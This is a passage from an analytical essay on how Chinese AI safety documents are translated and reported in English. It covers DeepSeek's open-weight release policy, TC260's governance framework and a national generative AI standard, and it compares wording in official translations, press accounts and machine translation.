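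The usual defence is that such a model adds little risk, because anyone can already download something better. US developers argue similarly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that Google DeepMind's framework formally allows deployment decisions to rest on "marginal risk increases relative to competitors". Tse and colleagues accept the reasoning for a single release but warn that small increases can add up over many. DeepSeek has to record both the marginal and the cumulative contribution of each model, along with the severity, likelihood and uncertainty of the harm. Cheng's account does not include a limit for the cumulative figure.

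### The recorded safety margin

The policy's central term for L3 is 安全裕度 (*anquan yudu*, "safety margin"), an engineering term. A bridge has a safety margin if it can carry more than the heaviest load its designers expect. In DeepSeek's rule, the margin lies between the red line and the 剩余风险 ("residual risk"), the risk that remains after mitigations. Few mitigations remain once users have downloaded the weights without DeepSeek's guardrails, and Tse and colleagues point out that users can undo a model's safety training with a few harmful examples. Estimates of residual risk are therefore less certain for open-weight models, which is a good reason to require a wider margin.

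US frameworks contain something similar to DeepSeek's margin. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists "buffers between evaluations and thresholds" among the ways developers' frameworks differ. A developer with such a buffer acts on a test result somewhat below the threshold, in case the test has missed something. DeepSeek's margin applies later, to the risk that remains after mitigations are in place.

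It is unclear how wide the margin must be. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement without fixed numerical limits and doesn't commit to publishing its full analysis of the margin. The policy's phrase is 经内部记录 ("internally recorded"), so a file that nobody outside the company sees would satisfy it. DeepSeek does have some checks, as its evaluation teams are independent of its release teams, and each model card must confirm that DeepSeek assessed the model under the policy, summarise the results and give the reasons for the release. An outsider could learn from the card that DeepSeek believes it has a margin, but perhaps not how it arrived at that margin.

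Guancha and Liu both write that the margin must be 充分 ("sufficient"), and TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) says the same in English. Cheng and ifeng Tech leave the word out when they state the rule, and without it any recorded margin would be enough, however thin. The policy probably contains the word, because two writers are more likely to have shortened the sentence than three are to have added the same word. A researcher who can't check the original should mark the word as uncertain.

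If DeepSeek finds the residual risk unacceptable, it can suspend the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to ifeng Tech. The L3 rule covers only the release of weights. A model that fails the rule could still run on DeepSeek's website if the company accepted the risk there, because the two channels need separate approvals.

### How reports restate the rule

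Cheng, Guancha and the body of ifeng Tech's article all use the construction 除非……否则不得 ("unless …, must not") for the L3 rule, so that wording almost certainly comes from the policy. Other accounts rephrase it.

| Account | Wording | Is it faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng, Guancha, ifeng Tech (article) | 除非……否则不得, "unless …, must not" | Yes |
| Liu | 只有……才可以, "only if …, may" | Yes |
| Yicai Global | "may be open-sourced only after" | Yes, but it adds a requirement |
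| TechNode | "cannot be published without documented evidence" | Yes, but it omits "internal" |
| ChinaTechNews | "permitted only if" | Yes, but the red lines become "critical thresholds" |
| ifeng Tech (page summary) | 原则上不得, "in principle must not" | No, it is too weak |

"Must not unless" and "may only if" both make the margin necessary but not sufficient for a release. The committee must also agree, as Liu, Yicai Global and ChinaTechNews all report, though a reader may take "may only after" as a promise that DeepSeek will release the weights once it has shown a margin. Cheng mentions the committee's approval only among the conditions for L2, so a reader who relies on her article alone could think that L3 models don't need it.

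Yicai Global's translation of Liu's article includes a requirement for "traceable internal written records", but Liu's Chinese has only 进行内部记录 ("make an internal record") and doesn't mention traceability. TechNode's "documented evidence" is accurate, but without "internal" it could suggest documents that outsiders can read. ChinaTechNews's change to "critical thresholds" matters more for comparisons, because a reader would probably think of the capability thresholds in US frameworks and would miss the link to the July framework's red lines.

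The policy allows one exception to the ban, the recorded margin. ifeng Tech's summary also mentions this exception, but its phrase 原则上 ("in principle") suggests that DeepSeek might allow others. The phrase appears in the short description that the site supplies for search engines and link previews, not in the article, and many people will read only that description. Guancha also makes the policy sound weaker by first reporting that DeepSeek is "considering" (正考虑) limits on some of its most advanced models, though it later states the rule with 不得 ("must not").

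Cheng's article also confuses three tiers with three red lines. It opens by saying that DeepSeek has drawn 三道安全红线, "three safety red lines", for its open models, and then describes the three tiers. Three tiers have only two boundaries between them, and neither is a red line, since DeepSeek may release models from all three tiers. Chinese readers will also recognise the phrase from the rules for property developers, which did set three red lines.

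ITHome (2026), in *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*, refers to three 防线 ("lines of defence") in its headline and a three-level standard in its text, so it apparently means the tiers as well. Cheng uses 防线 for the three layers of safeguards: training the model to be safe, guardrails on the servers, and measures for open-weight releases. In English, "three lines of defence" is also a standard banking term for business managers, risk officers and internal auditors. "Three tiers" is the only one of these phrases that describes L1 to L3 correctly. ifeng Tech's title uses 红线 for the conditions on open-sourcing high-risk models. That use is normal in journalism, but in the policy the red line is what DeepSeek measures the risk against.

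### A red line beside a US capability threshold

These terms differ both in what they limit and in what follows when a model or a country reaches the line.

| Term | What it limits or marks | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| 安全底线, TC260 | Harm to a broad list of interests | Prompt measures, by actors TC260 doesn't name |
| Yellow line, July framework | Signs that a model is becoming dangerous | Stronger safeguards |
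| Red line, July framework | Unacceptable outcomes, judged by a forecast | The developer suspends or postpones the release |
| 风险红线 ("risk red line"), DeepSeek | The same outcomes, judged by the residual risk | No release of L3 weights without a margin |
| Capability threshold, METR's definition | A model's ability | New mitigations |
| Red line, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* | A level of risk | The developer pauses |
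| Red line, Global Call | Applications, capabilities and behaviours | Whatever governments agree to enforce |

A table that includes both Chinese red lines and US capability thresholds needs one column for what triggers extra work and another for what blocks a release, because a red line is a reason to stop, while a capability threshold is usually a reason to do extra work. The July framework's yellow lines belong in the first column with the capability thresholds, and its red lines belong in the second with the conditions under which US developers halt deployment.

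DeepSeek's policy needs an entry in each column. The triggers are the boundaries between the tiers, and Cheng's account places the tiers and the red-line analysis together under 风险阈值 ("risk thresholds"). The entry for these boundaries has to include the word "relative" because a model's tier depends on how it compares with other models. Anthropic's lower threshold for weapons of mass destruction, in the version METR compared, depends on how much a model helps people with basic technical training. A DeepSeek model could give enough help to meet that threshold and still be L1 if a stronger open-weight model already existed. A model that gave very little help could be L3 if no other model gave more.

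The red line goes in the column for blocked releases, with a note that it applies to the weights of L3 models and that DeepSeek has published no figure for the margin. Its closest counterparts are the conditions for halting deployment in some US frameworks. The press accounts of DeepSeek's policy mention no conditions for halting development, so the cell for those should read "none reported" until someone has checked the full text.

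## Official English versions

Readers have to compare press accounts to work out what the central rule of DeepSeek's policy says. Framework 3.0 is easier to consult because TC260 published its own English translation in the same file as the Chinese text, but the translation differs from the Chinese in several places.

### Who issues them, and which text governs

Sheehan and Singer note that TC260 released official English translations of versions 1.0 and 2.0 of its framework. According to Geopolitechs, the Cyberspace Administration attached these translations to its own announcements. In TC260's file for version 3.0, the Chinese text begins on page 1 and the English on page 49.

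English from state media is not an official translation, even on a government website. When TC260 released its "AI Safety Governance Framework" in September 2024, the government's English site carried Xinhua's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024), which used Xinhua's own translations of the title and principles. Xinhua translated 包容 in the first principle as "accommodative", whereas TC260 used "inclusive".

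A reprint of an official translation keeps the official wording, but perhaps no one has checked it. When SESEC reprinted TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), it accepted no liability for errors in the English.

Treaties usually name the languages in which they are authentic, and each of those texts has equal force unless the parties agree otherwise. Official English editions of Chinese national standards usually state that the Chinese original is authoritative. Framework 3.0 has no such clause in its table of contents or its Chinese preface. The question of which version is authoritative hardly arises for the generative AI standard, because most foreign readers use CSET's English translation and the drafters wrote only the title in English.

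Framework 3.0 is guidance, not law, so a court is unlikely to have to choose between its Chinese and English texts. Wen Yuheng, a law professor quoted in China Daily, expects regulators to use the framework as a benchmark when they oversee companies. They will presumably read it in Chinese, which makes the Chinese text better evidence of what TC260 asks of companies. The English text shows what TC260 told foreign readers, so a careful comparison should include both wherever they differ.

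Official English also spreads easily, because a writer can quote it without defending the translation. Sheehan and Singer's article repeated TC260's odd phrase from version 2.0, "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of weapons, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* took it from the article.

### The headings of Framework 3.0

Each of the five principles has a Chinese heading made of two four-character phrases, separated by a comma with no conjunction. The table compares these headings with the English in TC260's table of contents and in the AGORA archive's copy of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024).

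| Chinese, version 3.0 | Literal sense | English, version 1.0 | English, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 包容审慎、确保安全 | Tolerant and prudent, ensure safety | Be inclusive and prudent to ensure safety | Be inclusive and prudent to ensure safety |
| 风险导向、敏捷治理 | Risk-oriented, agile governance | Identify risks with agile governance | Risk-oriented and agile governance |
| 技管结合、协同应对 | Combine technology and management, respond together | Integrate technology and management for coordinated response | Integrating technology and management for coordinated response |
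| 开放合作、共治共享 | Open cooperation, joint governance and sharing | Promote openness and cooperation for joint governance and shared benefits | Promoting openness and cooperation for joint governance and shared benefits |
| 可信应用、防范失控 | Trustworthy application, prevent loss of control | None | Ensuring trustworthy application and preventing loss of control |

In the first heading, the Chinese puts tolerance and safety in parallel phrases, but the English joins them with "to", which implies that regulators should be tolerant because tolerance makes AI safer. In the paragraph below the heading, the safety bottom line limits the tolerance. "Inclusive" may also make English readers think of including different groups of people. The Chinese means a tolerant attitude to new technology, which Xinhua's "accommodative" conveys better.

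The heading "Be inclusive and prudent to ensure safety" is probably left over from version 1.0, where all four English headings were commands ("Be", "Identify", "Integrate", "Promote"). The other three had changed by version 3.0. The "to" is therefore probably a translator's choice from 2024 rather than a sign of TC260's thinking in 2026.

The translation of 衍生 causes more trouble. It is "secondary" in heading 2.3, which names these risks, but "derivative" in heading 3.3, which introduces the measures against them. 衍生 describes something that arises out of something else, so "derivative" is closer. China's emergency law pairs 衍生 with another word, 次生, whose natural English translation is "secondary". "Secondary" can also mean "less important", which is badly misleading here because TC260 puts escape from human control in this class.

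SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* uses "derivative risks" for the same class of risks in the previous version. China Daily's interview with Wen also uses "derivative risks" where the Chinese text, in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), has 衍生风险, so "secondary" is the exception.

The inconsistency also makes it harder to match risks with the measures against them. Chapter 2 classifies the risks, and chapter 3 gives technical measures against each class. In Chinese, 衍生安全风险 appears in the corresponding headings of both chapters. An English reader who searches for "secondary safety risks" will find the section on the risks but may miss the section on the measures. The translation of 应对措施 also changes, from "countermeasures" in the title of chapter 3 to "safeguards" in the headings below it.

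### Bottom lines and human control

The main text deserves a closer comparison than the headings because translation can strengthen or weaken an obligation there. The first principle of Framework 3.0 includes the Chinese phrase 严守安全底线, "strictly hold the safety bottom line". The official English of version 1.0 reads "We make every effort to ensure AI safety" at the same point.

A promise to make every effort is weaker than a promise to hold a bottom line, because someone who makes every effort and fails has still kept the promise. The Chinese text of version 1.0 probably already contained 严守安全底线, since the rest of the English paragraph closely follows the later Chinese. If so, the translators replaced the stronger promise with the weaker one, and English readers in 2024 could not have known that TC260 had used the term.

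The same English paragraph contains two more additions. The Chinese sentence about prompt measures has no subject, but the 2024 English has "we" and "will take timely measures", which reads as a promise by the authors. TC260 writes standards and has no power of its own to deal with threats to national security, so "we" presumably means the Chinese authorities in general. Because of the added pronoun, a researcher who sorts commitments by who made them would record this as a government promise.

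The English of version 1.0 lists risks to national security first and risks to individuals last. The Chinese of version 3.0 begins with the public's rights, puts national security third and adds human survival. TC260 may have revised its list between 2024 and 2026, so identifying what the translation changed requires comparing the Chinese and English of the same version.

The fifth principle ends with a clause on human control, 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下, literally "ensure that AI is always under human control". An English version can weaken this by leaving out 始终 ("always"), or by requiring only that humans be *able* to control AI, which would allow long periods in which nobody does. In the English half of the file, this principle is on page 53 and the principle about the bottom line begins on page 51.

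An appendix on trustworthy AI in the English of version 2.0 contains what looks like a weaker version of the same sentence. The passage, which Sheehan and Singer quote, calls for a human control system "at critical stages", so that people keep the final decision. Because it is not part of the principles, it should be compared separately with its counterpart in version 3.0, Appendix 3, which begins on page 46 in Chinese and page 127 in English.

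### The association with two names

The official English name "China AI Safety and Development Association" is a deliberate choice, since a literal translation of 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络 would call it a "development and safety research network". English grammar doesn't require putting safety first. TC260's translators kept the Chinese order in version 1.0, where they wrote of "equal emphasis on development and security".

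The association's work gives a plausible reason for this word order. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that the association's main function was to represent China in international discussions, including those with other countries' AI safety institutes. Its founders launched it alongside the Paris summit in February 2025, and an English-language opinion piece called it China's version of an AI safety institute. Foreign officials can recognise it as a counterpart when "safety" comes first in its name. The order also gives a convenient abbreviation, CnAISDA, which contains the "AIS" of AISI.

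Chinese policy documents usually put 发展 before 安全, as TC260 does in the principles of Framework 3.0. This order might reflect a priority or just habit.

Singer and colleagues list members including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. These members keep their separate identities, which supports the literal "network" over "association". The word "research" is less accurate, because the association appeared mainly to represent China abroad and showed few signs of testing models itself, although several of its members test them.

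The evidence doesn't establish that the English name presents a development body to foreigners as a safety body. Singer and colleagues think many of the experts involved are genuinely worried about catastrophic risks, and that the government probably supports the association mostly because it wants to take part in global discussions while pursuing economic growth at home. On that account, the English name fits the founders' concerns, while the Chinese name fits the government's priorities. Neither name shows who chose the wording, how close the association is to the government, or what it will do when safety and development conflict.

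### The standard's two English titles

The official English title of GB/T 45654, the generative AI standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, is "Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service". Most English readers know the standard by CSET's title, which uses "Basic Safety Requirements" instead. Both "security" and "safety" are translations of 安全.

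CSET explains in a note that it uses "safety" in most places because the drafters mainly discuss accidents and unforeseen problems, not deliberate abuse or sabotage. That is reasonable for most of the standard's 31 risks, which concern harm from a model's output. "Safety" fits less well in the clauses on hidden backdoors and vulnerable software components, where CSET uses "security". The official title wrongly suggests that the whole document is about attackers.

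TC260's February 2024 document, on which the standard builds, already had the same official English title, including the word "security". The committee then chose "Safety" for its framework that September but used "security" again for the standard in April 2025, so this was not a simple change of policy from one word to the other. More likely, the drafters copied the earlier title, and a cybersecurity committee had long been used to writing "security" in the names of its standards.

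CSET's translators are not consistent either, although they have no image to protect. The standard's introduction mentions two companion standards on AI data, both with 安全规范 in their Chinese names. In the same sentence, CSET translates this as "Safety Specifications" in one name and "Security Specifications" in the other. Such differences can easily arise without any political purpose, because different translators worked at different times or a single translator was thinking about different contents.

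CSET's translation uses a different English title from the official one found in some Chinese sources, so a search for only one title may miss documents that use the other. Writers can avoid this problem by citing the standard's number, which is the same in Chinese and English.

### The industry pledge in two languages

The official English for the AI Safety Commitments of December 2024 is harder to establish. The list of signatories in AGORA's copy calls DeepSeek "Beijing DeepQuest", a name the company would hardly have approved, so software or an outside translator probably produced at least that list. The clauses may have a different origin. They contain the phrase "realistic safety risk baselines", and the expanded pledge of July 2025 has "realistic security and safety risk baselines". "Realistic" is such a loose translation of the Chinese that two translators are unlikely to have chosen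 it independently, so the December clauses probably come from the issuers' English or share a source with it.

The bilingual July edition is the safer basis for a comparison.

| Chinese, July 2025 | Official English | Effect of the English |
|---|---|---|
| 挑战 ("challenges") | "pressing challenges" | Adds urgency |
| 符合实际需求的 ("in line with actual needs") | "realistic" | Makes the baseline sound easier to meet |
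| 安全风险 (*anquan* risk) | "security and safety risk" | States both meanings of 安全 |

The first two changes have opposite effects on how committed the companies sound. The third removes an ambiguity that remains in the Chinese text. It may be a deliberate correction, since someone apparently added "security" to the December phrase and left "realistic" unchanged.

These comparisons don't necessarily apply to the December 2024 pledge. The issuers later rewrote parts of it, including the promise on "uncontrollable elements", so a difference between the December English and the July Chinese may come from revision rather than translation. The December 2024 Chinese text is the right source to quote for an argument that depends on one word of the earlier pledge.

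### Written for foreigners, or merely inconsistent?

These differences have two main explanations. The issuers may have chosen wording they expected foreign readers to like, or several people may have translated at different times without checking one another's work.

The association's name best supports the first explanation, because the body works mainly abroad and the change put first the word that foreign officials were looking for. TC260's titles also offer some support. TC260 uses "safety" for the framework, which has a full English text, and "security" for the standard, which officials wrote mainly for companies in China. Version 1.0 of the framework also had the declared purpose of building consensus among governments. But Sheehan and Singer conclude that version 2.0 was mainly for domestic readers, partly because of its role in producing Chinese standards.

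TC260 does not seem to have softened its framework for foreigners, since the English keeps passages that an editor trying to please Western readers would probably have toned down. Version 1.0 warns that "certain countries" may "maliciously disrupt the global AI supply chain", a barely disguised reference to American export controls. TC260 also kept "ideological security" in a list of things that AI-generated content could threaten, and devoted an entry to "cognitive warfare".

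Most of the remaining differences in wording are ordinary inconsistencies. "Secondary" and "derivative" appear in the same table of contents, which also misspells "management" as "managment". TC260 and the state news agency published different English versions of the framework's first title within a day of each other. These inconsistencies suggest that officials didn't weigh every English word, though they may still have chosen a few phrases carefully.

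A familiar English term may also accurately translate Chinese wording that already follows foreign usage. China Daily quotes an expert, Hong, as saying that version 2.0 brought China further into line with international norms and responded to shared concepts such as "trustworthy AI". In the fifth principle of version 3.0, "trustworthy" translates 可信, which appears in the Chinese heading. If TC260 adapted the idea for an international audience, it did so in the Chinese text, before translation.

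Omissions in the press can look more deliberate than they are. In the Chinese text of Wen's interview on 华侨网, the interviewer says the framework sets out prohibited acts and draws 红线 ("red lines") for downloading and using open-source models. China Daily's English version mentions open-source safety but neither the prohibitions nor the red lines. The newspaper labels its text as excerpts and prints none of the interviewer's questions, so it may have left these details out only to save space, rather than to make the framework sound milder abroad.

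The best evidence would be the translators' instructions and marked-up drafts. A draft with "development and safety research network" crossed out and a note about foreign safety institutes would settle the association's case. It would also help to know whether anyone wrote the English first, because then the Chinese would be the translation.

Without such records, a researcher can check whether the differences all lean the same way. Someone who doesn't know the purpose of the study should compare the Chinese and English of one document and mark each difference as more or less welcome to foreign readers. If the direction were random, at least nine out of ten differences would be marked "more welcome" about 1% of the time, and at least seven out of ten would be 17% of the time. This assumes that the differences are independent, so a translator's habit that recurs throughout a document should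 count once, as should a heading that TC260 copied from one version to the next.

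## Independent, press and machine translations

TC260 translated its own framework into English, but the generative AI standard came with only its title in English, and English accounts of DeepSeek's policy have come from journalists. For documents without a full official translation, foreign readers depend on independent translators, the press or software. These sources differ most in how easily a reader can check the English against the Chinese.

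### How CSET translates

CSET's translation of TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023) begins with a page about the translation. It gives the title and issuing committee in both languages, the date of the Chinese text, a link to it and an archived copy. It also names the translator, Etcetera Language Group, and the editor, Ben Murphy, who manages CSET's translations. Readers can use the archived copy to compare the two texts if TC260 moves or deletes its file, and they know whom to contact if they find a mistake.

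CSET puts the Chinese in brackets after terms that English readers might take too lightly. For example, the draft tells companies to guide their models towards "positive (积极正向) content". Readers who look up the Chinese phrase will find that Chinese officials use it for content that is also politically wholesome, while those who see only the English may think of cheerful answers.

CSET doesn't do this for the verbs that show how strong an obligation is. In one item on training data, a blacklist of sources "shall be established", and a source with too much illegal material "must be added" to it. Elsewhere, companies "should" take measures to keep minors off unsuitable services, and "it is best to" disclose some information about intellectual property. "Shall", "must" and "should" probably all translate 应 (a requirement), and "it is best to" probably translates 宜 (a recommendation). A researcher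 who sorted the English by strength would find four levels, though the Chinese most likely has two.

CSET's translations also take time, as the dates for six documents show.

| Document | Chinese text | CSET's translation | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft requirements for generative AI services | 11 October 2023 | 8 November 2023 | 4 weeks |
| Final version of those requirements | 29 February 2024 | 4 April 2024 | 5 weeks |
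| Draft national standard on the same subject | 17 May 2024 | 5 December 2024 | 6½ months |
| Guidelines for China's system of AI standards, 2024 edition | 2 July 2024 | 1 October 2025 | 15 months |
| Draft standard on data labelling | 3 April 2024 | 28 October 2025 | Almost 19 months |
| Draft standard on training data | 3 April 2024 | 7 November 2025 | 19 months |

The dates don't show how long the translations took, because CSET may have decided late to translate some documents. The standards body also causes delays. In December 2025, CSET complained that the body often withholds the full text of new generative AI standards for months. CSET had still not found a public copy of the final standards on labelling and training data, which China had issued in April.

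English readers may have a good translation of an outdated text. Between October 2023 and February 2024, TC260 added to its requirements a clause on assessing the supply chain of a model's hardware and software. Anyone who kept using the translated draft would have missed it.

CSET accepts translation requests through a form on its website. Even at its fastest pace in the table, its translation of DeepSeek's policy would not appear until the last days of December 2026, whereas journalists and software were translating the policy within hours.

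### How translation software chooses a word

Modern translation programs, including language models, write English one piece at a time, a piece being a word or part of one. At each step, the program calculates how likely every possible next piece is, given the Chinese text and the English it has written so far. The probability of a whole translation is the product of these steps:

$$P(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},\,x)$$

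A machine translation program translates 国家安全 ("national security") and 食品安全 ("food safety") reliably because it has learned from a very large number of translated sentences that "security" follows "national" and "safety" follows "food". It doesn't need to determine what 安全 means.

A program may translate a term inconsistently when the neighbouring words don't favour either meaning, as in 安全团队, which can be a company's "safety team" or "security team". Suppose the program gives "security" a probability of 52% and "safety" 48% (the figures are invented). If it always chooses the more likely word, it writes "security team". Two paragraphs later, the same team appears in a sentence about alignment, which shifts the probabilities to 45% and 55%, and the program writes "safety team". The English reader then thinks the company has two teams. Many language models also pick at random among the more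 likely words, so the same sentence can come out differently on a second attempt.

Software that translates sentence by sentence has no record of its earlier wording. Giving a language model the whole document in one prompt makes the English more consistent, because the Chinese definitions and the model's earlier choices both affect each new word. The translation is not necessarily more accurate. The model may repeat an early mistake to the end, and using one English term throughout would be wrong for a document such as Framework 3.0, which needs both "safety" and "security". The model may also shorten or skip passages in a long document, and counting the clauses afterwards can help catch this.

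A glossary sets the English for chosen terms. Some translation services force the listed words into the output, but a language model receives the glossary only as an instruction and may apply it in most places but miss others. The entry 安全 = "safety" would do more harm than good, since it turns 国家安全 into "national safety". A usable glossary lists the compounds separately and applies the longest match first: 国家安全 as "national security", 网络安全 as "cybersecurity", 安全裕度 as "safety margin", and only then 安全 alone as "safety/security".

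The glossary should also include 通用人工智能. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a late 2024 survey of Chinese institutions that resemble the US and UK AI safety institutes, gives two translations, the literal "general-purpose AI" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which often implies a much more advanced system. DeepSeek's policy, as reproduced by National Business Daily, opens by citing research suggesting that 前沿通用人工智能模型 may already have the potential to cause systemic consequences. If a translation program writes "frontier AGI models" here, DeepSeek will seem to be announcing that AGI exists. "General-purpose" is almost certainly right, because Cheng reports that DeepSeek promises a model card with every release of a 通用AI model, and the company can only mean its ordinary products.

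### Why a quality score doesn't settle the matter

Developers of translation software usually report a score for overall quality, which can hide mistakes in a few decisive words. The best-known measure, BLEU, compares the program's English with a human translation and counts the single words and the runs of two, three and four words that they share. Take a sentence of 20 words that matches the human version except for one word in the middle. It shares 19 of 20 single words, 17 of 19 pairs, 15 of 18 runs of three and 13 of 17 runs of four. BLEU takes the geometric mean:

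$$\left(\frac{19}{20}\cdot\frac{17}{19}\cdot\frac{15}{18}\cdot\frac{13}{17}\right)^{1/4}\approx 0.86$$

The score is 0.86 if the program wrote "large" instead of "big", and also if it wrote "may" instead of "must".

Newer measures use a neural network trained on human ratings and would probably penalize the second mistake more. But they still give a single score to a sentence or document, and one verb has little effect on that score. Evaluations by professional translators who mark each error and grade its severity are more informative, if the translators know which words express obligations.

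A high score on Chinese legal or policy text is therefore weak evidence that a program translates AI safety terms well, unless the testers scored those terms separately. A good test would use real sentences containing 安全, 失控, 红线 and 应. Two readers of Chinese would independently list acceptable English translations for each term, and where they disagreed about 安全, either word would count as correct. The testers would then run each program on single sentences and on whole documents, with and without a glossary, and report the share of correct translations for each term. CSET's published translations could supply the sentences but shouldn't be the only answer key, because CSET sometimes translates the same phrase in two ways.

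### What a news translation changes

Journalists also shorten what they translate. Yicai Global's English report on DeepSeek's policy has the same author as the Chinese report, Liu Xiaojie. The English report names two editors but no translator, and it doesn't link to the policy or the Chinese article. TechNode's report is shorter but links to the policy.

Like a machine, Yicai Global changes its English for 安全 from one sentence to the next.

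| Liu's Chinese | Yicai Global's English |
|---|---|
| 适用的安全评估 | the applicable safety assessment |
| 安全缓冲空间 | safety margin |
| 管理层、安全、法务 (teams) | management, security, legal |
| 社会整体的安全防御能力 | society's overall security defenses |
| 安全治理机制 | safety governance mechanisms |

Four of these choices are sensible. The third is a guess, because Liu's list of teams doesn't indicate which meaning she intended.

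Yicai Global's English version also changes smaller words. Liu writes that DeepSeek has set up an ethics committee (已设立), without saying when, but the English calls it "newly established". She writes that the committee has no fewer than seven members, and the English says that it "must" have at least seven. DeepSeek may well intend this as a requirement, but Liu's sentence has no word for "must". She also writes that the committee will invite outside experts when necessary (会邀请), which the English changes to "may". For models in the middle tier, L2, she describes a requirement for strict implementation of mitigations and the corresponding approval. The English applies "strict" to the approval instead of the mitigations.

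None of these changes is large, but together they make the committee look newer, more rule-bound and less committed to hearing outsiders than it does in Liu's Chinese.

The omissions matter more. The English version of Liu's article leaves out DeepSeek's tests without guardrails, her explanation that a model able to deceive is different from one inclined to deceive, and her closing doubt about whether companies will keep such promises when they conflict with commercial interests. A researcher who read only the English version would miss the testing without guardrails, which is one of the policy's most specific commitments.

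Translating the Chinese article in full would fix the omissions but still reproduce a journalist's paraphrase. The Chinese accounts define 失控 (loss of control) in different ways. Guancha describes systems that drift from their goals and finally escape human control (脱离人类控制), which sounds more dramatic than the others. In Liu's sentence, "reliably" applies only to guiding a model. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (Beijing News, 2026) defines loss of control as 人类无法再可靠地引导、修改或关停模型, "humans can no longer reliably guide, modify or shut down a model". Here "reliably" covers all three verbs, as it does in the EU's code of practice, so Liu probably changed the definition when she condensed it.

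### Three terms from DeepSeek's policy

Some differences between the English reports are only a matter of style, while others would change an entry in a comparison of safety frameworks.

| Chinese | English in the press | What a comparison might get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 人工智能科技伦理委员会 | AI Technology Ethics Committee; AI Science and Technology Ethics Committee | Whether the committee is DeepSeek's own idea |
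| 安全 (a team on the committee) | security | Whether safety staff take part in release decisions |
| 前沿参考集 or 前沿参考模型 | frontier models; leading closed-source models | Where the strictest tier begins |

Yicai Global's text calls the committee the "AI Technology Ethics Committee", but the keywords on the same page and ChinaTechNews both use "Science and Technology". Both translations are acceptable because 科技 is short for "science and technology" and often just means "tech". For most purposes the difference is harmless, since readers will recognize that both names refer to the same committee.

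The longer name is still preferable because 科技伦理 is an established legal term. China's trial measures on science and technology ethics review, in force since December 2023, require organisations that do ethically sensitive AI research to set up such a committee with at least seven members, which is also DeepSeek's minimum. A reader who sees "Technology Ethics" may think DeepSeek created the committee voluntarily, as some US companies did with their safety boards, when it may have done so at least partly to comply with these rules. The committee's role under the policy, approving the release of L2 and L3 weights, could still be voluntary.

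The team is harder to translate. Cheng writes 安全团队, which confirms that it is a team, but 安全 can mean either "safety" or "security". The committee deals with the dangers of models, which suggests "safety". But the word appears in a list of ordinary company departments, between management and legal, where it would usually mean the people who protect the company's systems and data. The choice affects any comparison of who decides, because "security" would suggest that DeepSeek approves dangerous models without involving a safety specialist, while "safety" would suggest that a dedicated safety team takes part. The Chinese supports neither conclusion, so the entry should read "safety/security team".

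The reference models mark where L3 begins. Cheng calls them 前沿参考集 ("frontier reference set"), while Guancha and ifeng Tech use 前沿参考模型 ("frontier reference model" or "models"). TechNode shortens this to "frontier models". That phrase can include open-weight models, and if the strongest open-weight model were a frontier model, little or no room would remain for L2 between the two groups. American readers may also think of California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, whereas DeepSeek's tiers depend on how a model performs in each area of risk.

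ChinaTechNews uses the phrase "leading closed-source models", probably paraphrasing wording like that in Beijing News, 全球领先的受控接口模型, "the world's leading models behind controlled interfaces". "Closed-source" describes what a developer keeps to itself, whereas "controlled interface" describes how users reach the model. The two usually coincide, but a laboratory may also have a stronger closed model that it has offered to nobody, and DeepSeek can't compare anything with that model. ChinaTechNews mentions access through an API (a connection for other companies' software) when it introduces these models, but its later, shorter phrase leaves this out. "Leading models available only through controlled services" is longer but less likely to mislead.

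Chinese doesn't mark the plural, so 达到前沿参考模型 could mean matching the best reference model, any one of them, or their general level. No English version settles which is meant. If matching any one is enough, many more models will be L3. Yicai Global's "frontier-model levels" suggests the general level, but that wording may have been chosen only because it reads smoothly in English.

The policy's title ends with 摘要 ("summary"), which ChinaTechNews keeps but Yicai Global and TechNode drop. Beijing News describes the document as the public summary of an internal framework, so a commitment missing from these 12 pages may exist in the longer text.

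### Commentary written by machines

On 4 December 2026, three columns about the policy appeared on the news site Sina Finance within five seconds of each other, under two account names. At least two end with a notice that AI generated the text from public information. Readers who see only a search excerpt or translate only the first paragraphs will miss the notice. Translation software also removes any awkward phrasing in the Chinese that might have made a native speaker suspicious.

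*DeepSeek的AI安全红线政策，符合国内的监管要求吗？* (2026) finds DeepSeek's AI safety red-line policy highly consistent with Chinese regulatory requirements, but doesn't name a single law, standard or clause. It matches DeepSeek's four risks with China's demands for content safety, although three of the four have no counterpart among the national standard's 31 risks. The column puts the slogan 谁发布谁负责, "whoever releases it is responsible", in quotation marks as the idea behind the policy. A translator could easily present this as a quotation from DeepSeek.

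The second labelled column, *DeepSeek设伦理委员会管开源，真能管住AI的安全风险吗？* (2026), describes what each team on the committee wants. The model team hopes to release quickly, the 安全 team tries to keep risk as low as possible, and the lawyers watch the limits of compliance. None of the news reports mentions these motives, and the program may have made them up, so they are not reliable evidence for choosing between "safety team" and "security team". The column also uses 安全底线 ("safety bottom line") where DeepSeek uses "red lines", so a researcher could wrongly conclude that the company had adopted TC260's term.

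Such columns also create false agreement. News reports disagree about whether the L3 safety margin must be "sufficient". The second labelled column and the third column both use 充足 ("ample"), but a program that drew on "public information" may have rephrased Liu's article, which had appeared seven hours earlier. The columns should therefore not be counted as independent evidence for the word.

Language models that search the web before answering can also pick up this material. A user who asks in English what DeepSeek promised may then get a machine translation of a guess generated by another system, with a link to a well-known Chinese news site.

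### A checking procedure

Most of these errors are cheap to catch if the researcher has the Chinese and someone to read it.

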